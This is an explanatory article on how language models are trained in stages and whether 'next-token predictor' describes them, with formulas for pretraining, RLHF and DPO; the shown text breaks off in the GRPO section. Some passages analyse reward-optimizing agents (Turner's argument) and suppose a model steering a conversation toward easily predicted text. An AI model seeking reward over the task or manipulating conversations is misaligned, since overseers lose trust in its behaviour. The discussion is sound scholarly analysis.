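# Multi-stage training and whether modern language models have next-token prediction as their objective

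## Training stages and the meanings of "next-token predictor"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such networks, which their developers train in several stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next small piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result, called the base model, continues documents. Post-training is everything developers do to the weights afterwards. They train the network on example answers, on judgements of its own answers, and on tasks whose solutions a program can check. The resulting model holds conversations, writes software and works through mathematics.

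People often call the finished assistant a "next-token predictor", sometimes as a neutral description but more often to make it sound less impressive. Critics of the phrase reply that it describes an early stage of training. The two sides can agree on every technical fact and still misunderstand each other, because the phrase may refer to how the system produces text, how its developers trained it, what people use it for, or what it is trying to do, if anything. Distinguishing these meanings requires some knowledge of what happens at each stage of training.

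### From raw text to an assistant

A token is a unit of text, typically a word or part of one. The essay *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) describes a language model as a complicated function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution for a single further token. The distribution assigns a probability to every token in the model's vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", a competent model gives "mat" a high probability, "floor" a lower one and "although" a probability close to zero. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Engineers call models that work this way autoregressive. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions or trillions of adjustable numbers inside it, and every stage of training changes those numbers.

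In pretraining, the text supplies the right answers. In a sentence that begins "The cat sat", the answer after "The" is "cat", and the answer after "The cat" is "sat". The loss measures how badly the model did on each prediction. It is zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability of one, as the blog post *LLMs Do Not Predict the Next Word* explains, and it rises as that probability falls. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and the process repeats over 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *Lecture 1* of the researcher Nathan Lambert's course on post-training.

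In instruction tuning, developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the network to predict the answers token by token, usually leaving its predictions of the requests out of the loss. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course, that this is the same next-token loss as before, applied to data that contains only the question-and-answer format. As far as its training goes, an instruction-tuned model still predicts text from an outside author, who is now always somebody answering a request.

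Preference optimization trains a model on comparisons between whole answers instead of on a correct next token. People, or language models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In the classic version, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores. The language model then writes its own complete answers, the reward model scores each with a single number, the reward, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the model's output probabilities move from those of a reference model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs.

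Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the learned reward model with a test. A program compares the last line of a calculation with the known result, or runs the model's code, and rewards the whole answer if it passes. The reward does not depend on the intermediate steps, and no demonstration prescribes them.

In reinforcement learning, the network is called a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the methods, treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The network's input and output have the same form as in pretraining. But pretraining scores the probabilities as forecasts of what a document contains, while reinforcement learning treats them as propensities to act, which can be good or bad without being accurate or inaccurate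 about anything.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the pattern of instruction tuning, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. By Lambert's count, Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and then about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. For DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became the main stage, and the company trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on the base model without instruction tuning. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a newer pattern, in which several developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match the specialists' token probabilities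 on text that the final model has written. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists. In this pattern, the last stage comes after reinforcement learning but scores single tokens again, with another network's distribution as the target instead of a human document.

### One prompt, several models

Lambert gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to two models. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, answers George W. Bush, then continues with text that mentions the governor of Florida, an executive order, John McCain, a deadline under a gambling law, and 2009 being a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the same family, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

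The base model had the fact but no tendency to treat the fragment as a question or to stop once it had answered. Since Tülu 3 went through all three kinds of post-training, comparing it with the base model can't show which stage produced the difference. General experience suggests what each stage typically contributes. A model with instruction tuning alone would probably reply "George W. Bush" in a sentence and stop, because its training examples had that form. Preference optimization tends to make the reply fuller and friendlier, with the dates of the terms or some context that raters like. A reasoning model, which has had extensive reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, would often write out some working first: Bush took office in January 2001 and left in January 2009, and 2006 falls between those dates, so the answer is Bush. The working is unnecessary for such an easy question, but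 it can determine whether the model gets a hard problem right. This is one reason DeepSeek-R1's answers grew longer during reinforcement learning, as Calvin University's course slides, *Training Pipeline*, note.

Base models are less likely to answer a prompt when the likeliest document does not contain the answer near the top. In University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), the prompt "List three causes of World War I." led Ministral-3-8B Base, a small model from the French company Mistral, to produce a user name, a date in November 2013 and a heading for answers, as on a homework-help website, but no causes. The difference between base models and assistants may be shrinking, however. Lambert remarks that base models are becoming more flexible as developers improve the mix of pretraining data and add further training towards the end of pretraining.

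### Four things the phrase can mean

In its plainest sense, "next-token predictor" describes a model's output format. Every autoregressive assistant emits one token at a time, each drawn from a distribution that depends on the tokens before it, and no amount of post-training changes this. One reader replied to The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that models at all stages of production are next-token predictors, which is correct in this sense.

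The phrase can also describe a training objective, the quantity that a stage adjusts the weights to optimize. In this sense, it fits pretraining exactly and also fits instruction tuning, but it misdescribes reinforcement learning. Garrin McGoldrick, whose essay Downes summarizes, illustrates this with two chess programs. One learns to predict the move a grandmaster would play, while the other learns, partly from its own games, to choose the move with the best chance of winning. Both output a move, but McGoldrick finds it strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

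The phrase "next-token predictor" may also describe a system's function, meaning the purpose it serves for its makers and users. The suggestion bar on a phone keyboard is for prediction, and it succeeds when it shows the word the user was about to type. An assistant asked for a proof succeeds if the proof is valid, whether or not anyone could have guessed its wording. Because function depends on use, the same weights can have two functions. A scholar who runs an assistant over old newspapers to see which words get a low probability is using it as a predictor, whatever its developers intended.

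The most contentious meaning concerns the network's proximate aim, which is the goal, if any, that the running network itself represents or pursues. A network whose proximate aim was accurate prediction would act to make its predictions accurate. It might steer a conversation towards text that is easy to predict, if it had some influence over the conversation. But a network can also predict very well without having any aim, as a tide table does.

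Producing output one token at a time doesn't show how a system was trained, what its goals are, or whether it plans ahead. A program that recites a stored poem can do it without any training, and a chess program that prints its moves as text does it after training purely to win. A person typing a letter also produces text piece by piece, but has many aims and is seldom trying to guess the next word. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* argues that if training can find either a structure that helps with many later tokens or one that helps only with the next, it will probably favour the first. This is plausible because the loss counts every token in a passage and the network can reuse at later positions what it computed at earlier ones. The argument gives a reason to expect some planning, but doesn't establish how much a given model does.

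The training objective does not determine the proximate aim either. Grandmasters play to win, so one good way to predict their moves is to look for winning moves. The program that learned to predict grandmasters might therefore contain a search for winning moves, even though it was trained only to predict. Conversely, a program trained to win might contain only a large stock of habits that happened to win.

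### Optimized for and optimizing

The last two paragraphs rely on a distinction between what a system was optimized for and what it is optimizing. Lambert's textbook introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that learns by trial and error, earning reward while the room stays near 70°F. It learns to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The learning process optimized this rule for reward, but the rule itself only compares a temperature reading with a number. It contains no representation of reward and would work the same way if the rewards stopped. The thermostat may not even be pursuing a warm room, since a lamp beside the sensor would keep the heater off while the room was cold.

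Biologists, following Ernst Mayr, similarly distinguish ultimate causes from proximate ones. The ultimate cause of a warbler's autumn flight south is that warblers which left before winter had more surviving offspring. The proximate cause is that shortening days alter the bird's hormones, which trigger the flight. Both explanations are true, and the ultimate one does not imply that the bird is thinking about offspring. A model's training objective is like an ultimate cause, while the model's own aims, if it has any, are like proximate causes. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* bases its argument on this comparison. The comparison fits an assistant less well than a bird in one respect, because natural selection applied a single criterion, reproductive success, throughout the warbler's ancestry, whereas an assistant's weights are trained on several criteria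 in succession. There may therefore be no single thing that training optimized the assistant for.

### Layering, reshaping and composition

Later training stages could affect the mechanisms built in pretraining in three ways. Under layering, later training selects, reweights or triggers these mechanisms and leaves them largely intact. Under reshaping, it alters them or builds new ones, so the old mechanisms alone cannot explain the model's behaviour. Composition is an intermediate case, in which later training combines old mechanisms into a procedure that the base model did not run. For example, suppose a base model can add, spot an arithmetical slip and rewrite a line, each when the text requires it. Post-training could combine these existing abilities into a new routine that adds, checks and rewrites until the check passes.

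Layering has had prominent defenders. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper quoted in Lambert's textbook *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), held that knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", with later training teaching mostly format. Lambert thinks this undersells post-training, but he holds a similar view, that post-training draws out what the base model already contains. He cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed almost nothing except the post-training. The rise is consistent with layering, but also with post-training having built something new. In the textbook's September 2026 edition, Lambert limits his view to lighter recipes and expects it to fail for models with very large reinforcement learning runs.

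The share of compute used for a training stage does not determine whether it produces layering or reshaping. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model, but a small amount of training can still change something important in how a model works. The field's terminology can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues use "policy reshaping" for improving behaviour within regions that the model can already reach, which is much closer to layering as defined above. They also classify methods by their effect on outputs, whereas layering and reshaping are claims about mechanisms, and an old mechanism can produce new behaviour.

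Evidence for each account would therefore have to come from outputs and from inside the network.

| Account | In the outputs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Layering | The base model shows the behaviour under a suitable prompt, or in a few of many samples | The components that produce the behaviour in the assistant already do the same work in the base model |
| Composition | The base model manages each step when prompted for that step, and fails at the whole even in many samples | The components are old, and the links that run them together appear only after post-training |
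| Reshaping | The base model fails at some necessary step under every prompt that researchers try | A component has no working counterpart in the base model, or an old one now computes something else |

A single sound success by the base model shows that it could already produce the behaviour, but even a hundred failures may only mean that it needed more attempts or a better prompt. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The claim that later training reshaped the model becomes stronger if the base model still fails as k grows.

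The contents of the pretraining data can also be relevant to the question. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis et al. (2026) study a task in which a model must say whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. They prove, for a simplified linear model, that next-token prediction followed by reinforcement learning learns the task efficiently as long as worked-out demonstrations are not exponentially rare in the data. Layering would lead us to expect this, since the later stage has a rare behaviour to amplify. But the proof does not show that reinforcement learning must fail when the demonstrations are missing.

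## The argument from levels of explanation

In a February 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued against people who dismiss assistants as next-token predictors, using the distinction between what a system was optimized for and what it is optimizing. He defends the levels claim, the view that next-token prediction explains how a language model came to be the way it is but does not describe what the model does or aims at when it runs.

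The argument's first premise is that a process can select for a result without producing a system that aims at that result. The second is that next-token prediction is the process that shaped language models. A model could therefore get its structure from next-token prediction without trying to predict anything. Inferring from its training that it is "just" predicting confuses how the model arose with how it works.

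### Nested loops

Alexander supports the first premise with human examples. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet somebody working on a sum thinks about the sum, not about how the answer might lead to good grades, a job and children. A monk who takes a vow of celibacy decides not to reproduce, using a brain that evolved for reproduction. One such case is enough to show that a system selected for a result may not aim at it.

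He then describes people and AI systems as products of nested optimization loops, in which an outer process creates a learning process and the learning process builds the machinery that thinks.

| Level | Human being | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer loop | Evolution, which favours reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
| Inner loop | Learning by predicting the next sense-datum | Learning by predicting the next token |
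| What the learning builds | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | A model of the world, and comparable methods |
| How the hardware does it | Neurons in patterns nobody notices from the inside | Weights and activity in equally strange patterns |

The human side of the inner loop relies on predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction fails. In Alexander's example, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". When the child later does a sum alone, with no teacher to predict, the child simply adds. Alexander concludes that people are predictors on the same levels as AI systems, so the phrase can't be used to separate real thought from imitation.

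This parity between people and AI is a stronger claim than his argument needs. Neuroscientists still dispute how much of the brain's learning predictive coding explains, but the monk would be a counterexample even if it explained very little. Alexander concedes that his comparison with reproduction mixes two levels, since evolution belongs to the outer loop and next-token prediction to the inner one. He keeps the comparison because he expects that more opponents will accept that evolution shaped them than that their brains run on prediction.

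The forum essay *Two notions of a goal* gives a reason to prefer the inner loop as the comparison. Apart from a few innate dispositions such as suckling, people learn from feedback which states of the world to pursue, so the difference between the standard that guides learning and the states a learner pursues also arises within a single lifetime. Once an agent's training has ended, the two are completely separate, because the agent continues to choose actions but no longer learns from the results. This is true of most deployed language models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them.

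Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, had already made the evolutionary comparison, joking that humans are "just next-child producers". They were arguing against the assumption that a simple objective must yield a simple system. They also suggest that, because people wrote most of the training text for purposes of their own, a network might learn to model those purposes, which should help it predict the text. A base model could then represent many goals, such as winning an argument or selling a car, without itself pursuing accurate prediction.

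The first premise removes one reason for assuming that a language model aims to predict accurately, but it does not show that the model lacks this aim. A model could have turned out to have it, just as many people do want children.

### Counting to the end of the line

Alexander cites a study from Anthropic, Claude's developer, as an example of what next-token prediction can produce. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails or court rulings.

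A person can see how close a line is to the margin, but the model receives only a list of token numbers. It has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how long the document's lines usually are, and whether the next word will fit. In one test passage, no line exceeds 50 characters, and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, and adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct next token is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

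The researchers traced how the network does this. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The network encodes this character count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions of its internal activity. This uses fewer dimensions than giving every possible count its own, and distinguishes the counts better than a single dimension would. The network encodes the line width similarly. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, then rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two match when the count is a certain distance from the line width. Several heads, each sensitive to a different distance, together estimate the number of characters remaining. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word to determine whether the model predicts a line break.

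To check this account, the researchers deleted the part of the network's activity that carried the character count. Predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced this activity with the activity for a different count, the model changed whether it predicted a line break.

This is good evidence that the network counts and compares, and it refutes the crude picture that Alexander ridicules, in which a model predicts by merely looking up how often one token follows another. It is weaker evidence about aims, because the researchers were tracing quantities, not looking for a goal. The computation in this example also ends in an estimate of the next token, so "predicting the next token" is a fair description of what this part of the network does when it runs. The study therefore supports the levels claim mainly as a point about method, because nobody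 could have inferred the rotating curves from the training objective.

Anthropic had post-trained Claude 3.5 Haiku before releasing it, so the study alone can't show that pretraining built the counting mechanism. Pretraining is still the more likely source. Gurnee and colleagues describe line breaking as common in pretraining text and natural for a pretrained model. In earlier work they cite, predicting line breaks in fixed-width text formed one of the top 400 skill clusters in the smallest Pythia model, a base model with 70 million weights. Post-training probably did little to teach the skill, since assistants seldom write to a fixed line width.

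### The objection from later training

Alexander mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback at the start of his essay, while summarizing Kelsey Piper's article in The Argument, but then takes a different approach. His second premise therefore includes only one of the several objectives that shaped an assistant, and needs to include the others.

The negative half of Alexander's conclusion still holds after this correction, because it applies to any objective. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the same argument about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. By this definition, a person who would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza than the pizza itself is optimizing for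 reward. Turner argues that training an agent with reward does not necessarily make it a reward optimizer.

He starts by observing that, in the common algorithms he considers, reward adjusts the network after it has acted. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The adjustment strengthens the computations that led to that action, such as recognizing the rubbish and grasping it. It would strengthen thoughts about the button only if the robot had such thoughts and they contributed to its action.

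Reward also coincides with other things. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object present, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for reward. Turner adds that something similar is true of the loss used in other kinds of training. On a page of correct sums, for instance, a network that adds and a network that adds in order to predict the page could assign the same probabilities. They would then have the same loss, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

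Turner's logical claim is that selection for reward need not produce a reward optimizer. He notes that inferring a reward optimizer from such selection would be invalid even if reinforcement learning happened to produce one. His empirical claim is that trained agents will not primarily value reward. This prediction depends partly on the idea that agents early in training do not think about reward, so training has no such thoughts to reinforce. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already learned the concept of reward from its training text, which makes his prediction less certain for assistants than for the robot.

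Correcting the second premise narrows the levels claim. Next-token prediction shaped an assistant first and other objectives shaped it later, and an objective can shape a network without becoming the network's proximate aim.

### What to call a finished assistant

Piper was replying to Tyler Austin Harper, who had written in *The Atlantic* that chatbots make statistically informed guesses about the next word. She argues that prediction is just the first step and that almost all of assistants' intelligent behaviour comes from the work that follows. Her evidence comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model that she ran on her laptop. When she asked it who was president in 1880 and told it to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued with a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor, while Claude attempted a poem. But GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than Claude, and Piper herself calls it a very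 weak predictor, so the comparison can't show how much post-training contributed. A large base model is much closer to its post-trained version. For example, Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly named George W. Bush.

Piper also suggests that it would be far more accurate to call assistants machines for finding the response their creators will approve of most. This reasonably describes preference optimization, although it leaves out rewards from automatic checks. But as a description of what the running model does, it repeats the mistake Alexander identified, with approval in place of prediction.

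The reader who told Piper that models at all stages are next-token predictors added that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information in an assistant is already in the base model. But any change in a model's output is a shift in its distribution, even one produced by entirely new machinery. The claim about information may well be right, and Hussain and colleagues agree that the vast majority of data and compute went into pretraining, but the information in a model doesn't determine how the model uses it.

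Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but is misleading as a complete account. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, which connected OpenAI's Codex model to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This is a good reason to specify the whole system when discussing its abilities, but it concerns the model's tools more than its training.

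Lin also rejects the idea that post-training adds a removable filter to a neutral core, because instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that store the model's knowledge. DeepSeek-R1's censorship of topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests comes partly from filters in DeepSeek's app and partly from the model's weights. The censorship in the weights isn't a separate filter, but it isn't permanent either, since outside groups have reduced it by further training or by editing the weights, while preserving most of the model's other abilities. The case still doesn't settle whether post-training adds a layer to the model or reshapes it, because training can alter every weight slightly and still change only which existing mechanisms become active.

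In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue that a product gains a new function when people use it in a new way and its makers also develop it for that use. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. People also use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem to have changed the basic product little since, so the philosophers still consider it a water displacer. Assistants meet both conditions, because people use them to get answers and advice and developers train them further for that use.

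This notion of function is stricter than one based on use alone, so an assistant would not gain a new function just because a scholar used it to search old newspapers. But function in this sense still comes from design history, and knowing what an assistant is for does not settle whether it has any aims.

Grzankowski and colleagues have a second argument, which applies equally to base models. If one system is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict tokens, but that fact alone doesn't explain why only the first knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. Grzankowski and colleagues compare people whose explanations stop at next-token prediction with biologists who tried to explain evolution entirely through competition between genes and overlooked how genes work together in a genome. A defender of the phrase could reply that the two systems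 learned from different text, which seems enough to explain what each one knows. It would not explain how either system organizes or uses its knowledge. To learn that, researchers have to look inside the system, as Gurnee and colleagues did with line breaks.

Some AI commentators go further than Piper and describe frontier assistants as reinforcement learning models that developers initialized with a text predictor. Reinforcement learning would get almost nowhere in a domain as large as language without the many concepts a model learns in pretraining. Rewards can then improve skills such as coding beyond the level of the people who wrote the training text. The description "text predictor with some post-training" covers the same stages in the same order, and differs only over which stages matter more. Defenders of this older description sometimes point out that pretraining provides far more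 pieces of feedback than the later stages.

Which description is better plausibly depends on what one wants to know. Pretraining explains why Llama 3.1 405B Base could name the president in 2006, while post-training explains why Tülu 3 stopped once it had answered. To judge whether an assistant's coding will level off at the standard of the best human programmers, one needs to know that developers reward code for working. Pretraining may again be the better explanation for an assistant's character, if later training mainly selects a persona that the base model could already produce. Unless the question is specified, it is hard to say what the two sides disagree about.

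Some people accept that assistants have broader objectives but hold that a base model's only objective is to predict the next token. If a base model seems to take account of where a passage is going, they argue, that is only because doing so helps it predict the next token. They say preference-trained models have objectives that cover whole episodes, because their rewards depend on whole episodes. As evidence, they cite poetry. When asked for a poem that doesn't rhyme, some early preference-trained assistants began as instructed and then drifted back into rhyme, as if steering towards something raters would like. Older base models tended to finish the poem and move on to another kind of text, such as readers' comments.

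A pretraining document is fixed, so the model's prediction has no effect on what comes next, whereas in reinforcement learning each token affects the rest of the answer. Reinforcement learning can therefore favour tokens because of what they lead to. But a strong habit of rhyming would explain the poems as well as a desire for high ratings would, and the example of the celibate monk shows that the step from "trained on the next token" to "cares about the next token" is unreliable. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the opposite forecast. It holds that an AI trained to be very good at prediction would probably not end up caring only about prediction, but neither forecast follows from the training objective alone.

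### Asking for improbable text

Piper offers a useful test for these descriptions. When asked, an assistant can write grammatical English that is very surprising in its context. She asks how language models could produce the least likely next token if they could only produce the most likely one. She answers that the two tasks are very similar, so prediction is a capacity the model can also use to choose unlikely tokens.

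Choosing the least likely token at every step would produce gibberish, so "backwards" can't mean that. The surprising words are improbable only if we ignore the request. After "The cat sat on the", the word "gearbox" might have a probability of one in a million. If the text begins by asking for an ending nobody would expect, a good predictor might raise that to one in a thousand, because a surprise usually follows such a request. Piper's critical reader can therefore maintain that the assistant is still predicting. Her example refutes only the idea that a predictor must always write something ordinary.

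The example supports the levels claim. To find a word that is both surprising and grammatical, the network probably has to represent what a reader would expect and then use that representation to select a different word. The expected word would then be an input to another computation, as the character count was in the line-break study. This fits Piper's description of prediction as a capacity. The example doesn't show whether the model is trying to surprise the user, follow the instruction or do anything at all.

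Post-training explains why the assistant, unlike GPT-2, treats the words as a request, which is a simpler part of the example. Both Piper and those who call assistants reinforcement learning models would expect this. On the philosophers' account of function, the assistant succeeds if its sentence is surprising and grammatical, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

An example from *If Anyone Builds It* better distinguishes the effects of the training stages. ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke will end with a swear word, yet it will often switch to a cleaner punchline halfway through because its later training discouraged swearing. The user hasn't asked for anything unexpected, so the request can't explain the change. The model may still be predicting how a polite assistant would finish the joke. That would be plausible if the base model also favoured the clean ending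 when prompted with a polite assistant as the speaker. If the base model still favoured the swear word under every such prompt, the clean punchline would have to come from something post-training had changed.

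## What each stage's objective asks for

Whether a model is still predicting when it switches to a clean punchline depends partly on its training objectives, which can be written down exactly. Every stage adjusts the same weights to make some tokens more probable and others less. The stages differ in who wrote the tokens and in whether each token is scored separately or the whole answer gets a single score.

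| Stage | Who wrote the scored text | What there is to predict | What earns the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Authors of documents | Every next token | Each token |
| Instruction tuning | Authors of example answers | The tokens of the answer | Each token |
| Training a reward model | Usually language models | Which answer a rater preferred | A pair of whole answers |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The model in training | Nothing | A whole answer |
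| Direct preference optimization | Usually language models, beforehand | Which answer a rater preferred | A pair of whole answers |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model in training | Nothing | A whole answer |

### Forecasts of text

For a document made of the tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, the pretraining loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term in the pretraining loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. If half of all documents that begin in a certain way continue with "mat" and half with "floor", a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each word a probability of 0.5. The ideal result of pretraining is therefore a model whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text,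 including the frequencies of mistakes and insults.

Minimizing the next-token loss also maximizes the probability the model assigns to whole training documents, because a document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A model that predicted every token perfectly would therefore predict whole paragraphs perfectly too. The objective is local only in that each token has its own correct answer and its own term in the loss.

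Instruction tuning uses the same formula but adds up only the terms for the answer's tokens. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, gives the example of a request with 1,000 tokens and an answer with 50. If developers counted every token, about 95 per cent of the terms would come from the request, and the model would mostly learn to reproduce what users type. Masking removes the request from the loss, but the model still uses it as context for the answer.

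An ideal instruction-tuned model would reproduce the distribution of answers that the demonstrators would write. If three in ten of them gave the same wrong date for a battle, the model would give that date 30 per cent of the time, because cross-entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds such a measure by using comparisons between answers. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, instruction tuning gives the model a specific response to learn, whereas RLHF indicates which responses are better and which to avoid.

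### From comparisons to a reward

To turn comparisons into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards imply that raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and a lead of one point implies that they choose the higher-scoring answer 73 per cent of the time. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under the model. The reward model is thus also a predictor, but it predicts choices between texts. The Bradley–Terry assumption is a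 simplification, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it isn't reasonable for judgements pooled across many raters. Pooled preferences can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no single score can reproduce that pattern.

The language model $\pi$ then learns to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

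The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means an average over answers that the model itself writes, so there is no outside text to check its predictions against. The KL term averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model makes those answers than the reference model $\pi_0$ does. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this difference. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes the base model.

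This objective has an exact optimum. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and dividing by a constant $Z$, which makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective leaves

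$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum exactly when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof and describes the result as well known in older work on control.

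Suppose a model can end a joke with a swear word or with either of two clean punchlines. The reference model gives these endings probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The swear word earns a reward of 0 and each clean ending earns 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the exponential multiplies the weight of each clean ending by $e^2$, or about 7.39. The weights become 0.70, 1.48 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25.

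| | Swear word | First clean ending | Second clean ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first clean ending stays twice as likely as the second in every row because both have the same reward, so the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. At $\beta = 0.5$ the model still swears sometimes, because removing the rest of the swearing would raise the penalty by more than it raised the reward. A model that never swore would get a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.60, for a total of 0.40, whereas the optimum scores 0.54.

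### Training on pairs and on test results

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, relies on the rearranged formula for the reward. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so the awkward constant $Z$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Developers can then put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the pairs directly. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

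$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

In the example, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ made the first clean ending 2.53 times as likely as before and the swear word 0.34 times as likely. The ratio of those factors is 7.39, and its natural logarithm is 2. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, the original difference in reward. So Lambert says that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core", although there is no separate reward model.

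DPO resembles instruction tuning in practice, since developers feed in stored text and compute token probabilities. But its loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred answer has changed relative to that of the rejected one. If both probabilities fell by half, the loss would stay the same. The loss can even improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. A next-token prediction loss on the preferred answer would get worse in that case.

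For checkable tasks, the reward is typically 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails, and the objective is the expected reward, with or without a KL penalty. Group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for R1, estimates how to improve it by sampling a group of $G$ answers to each problem. Each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

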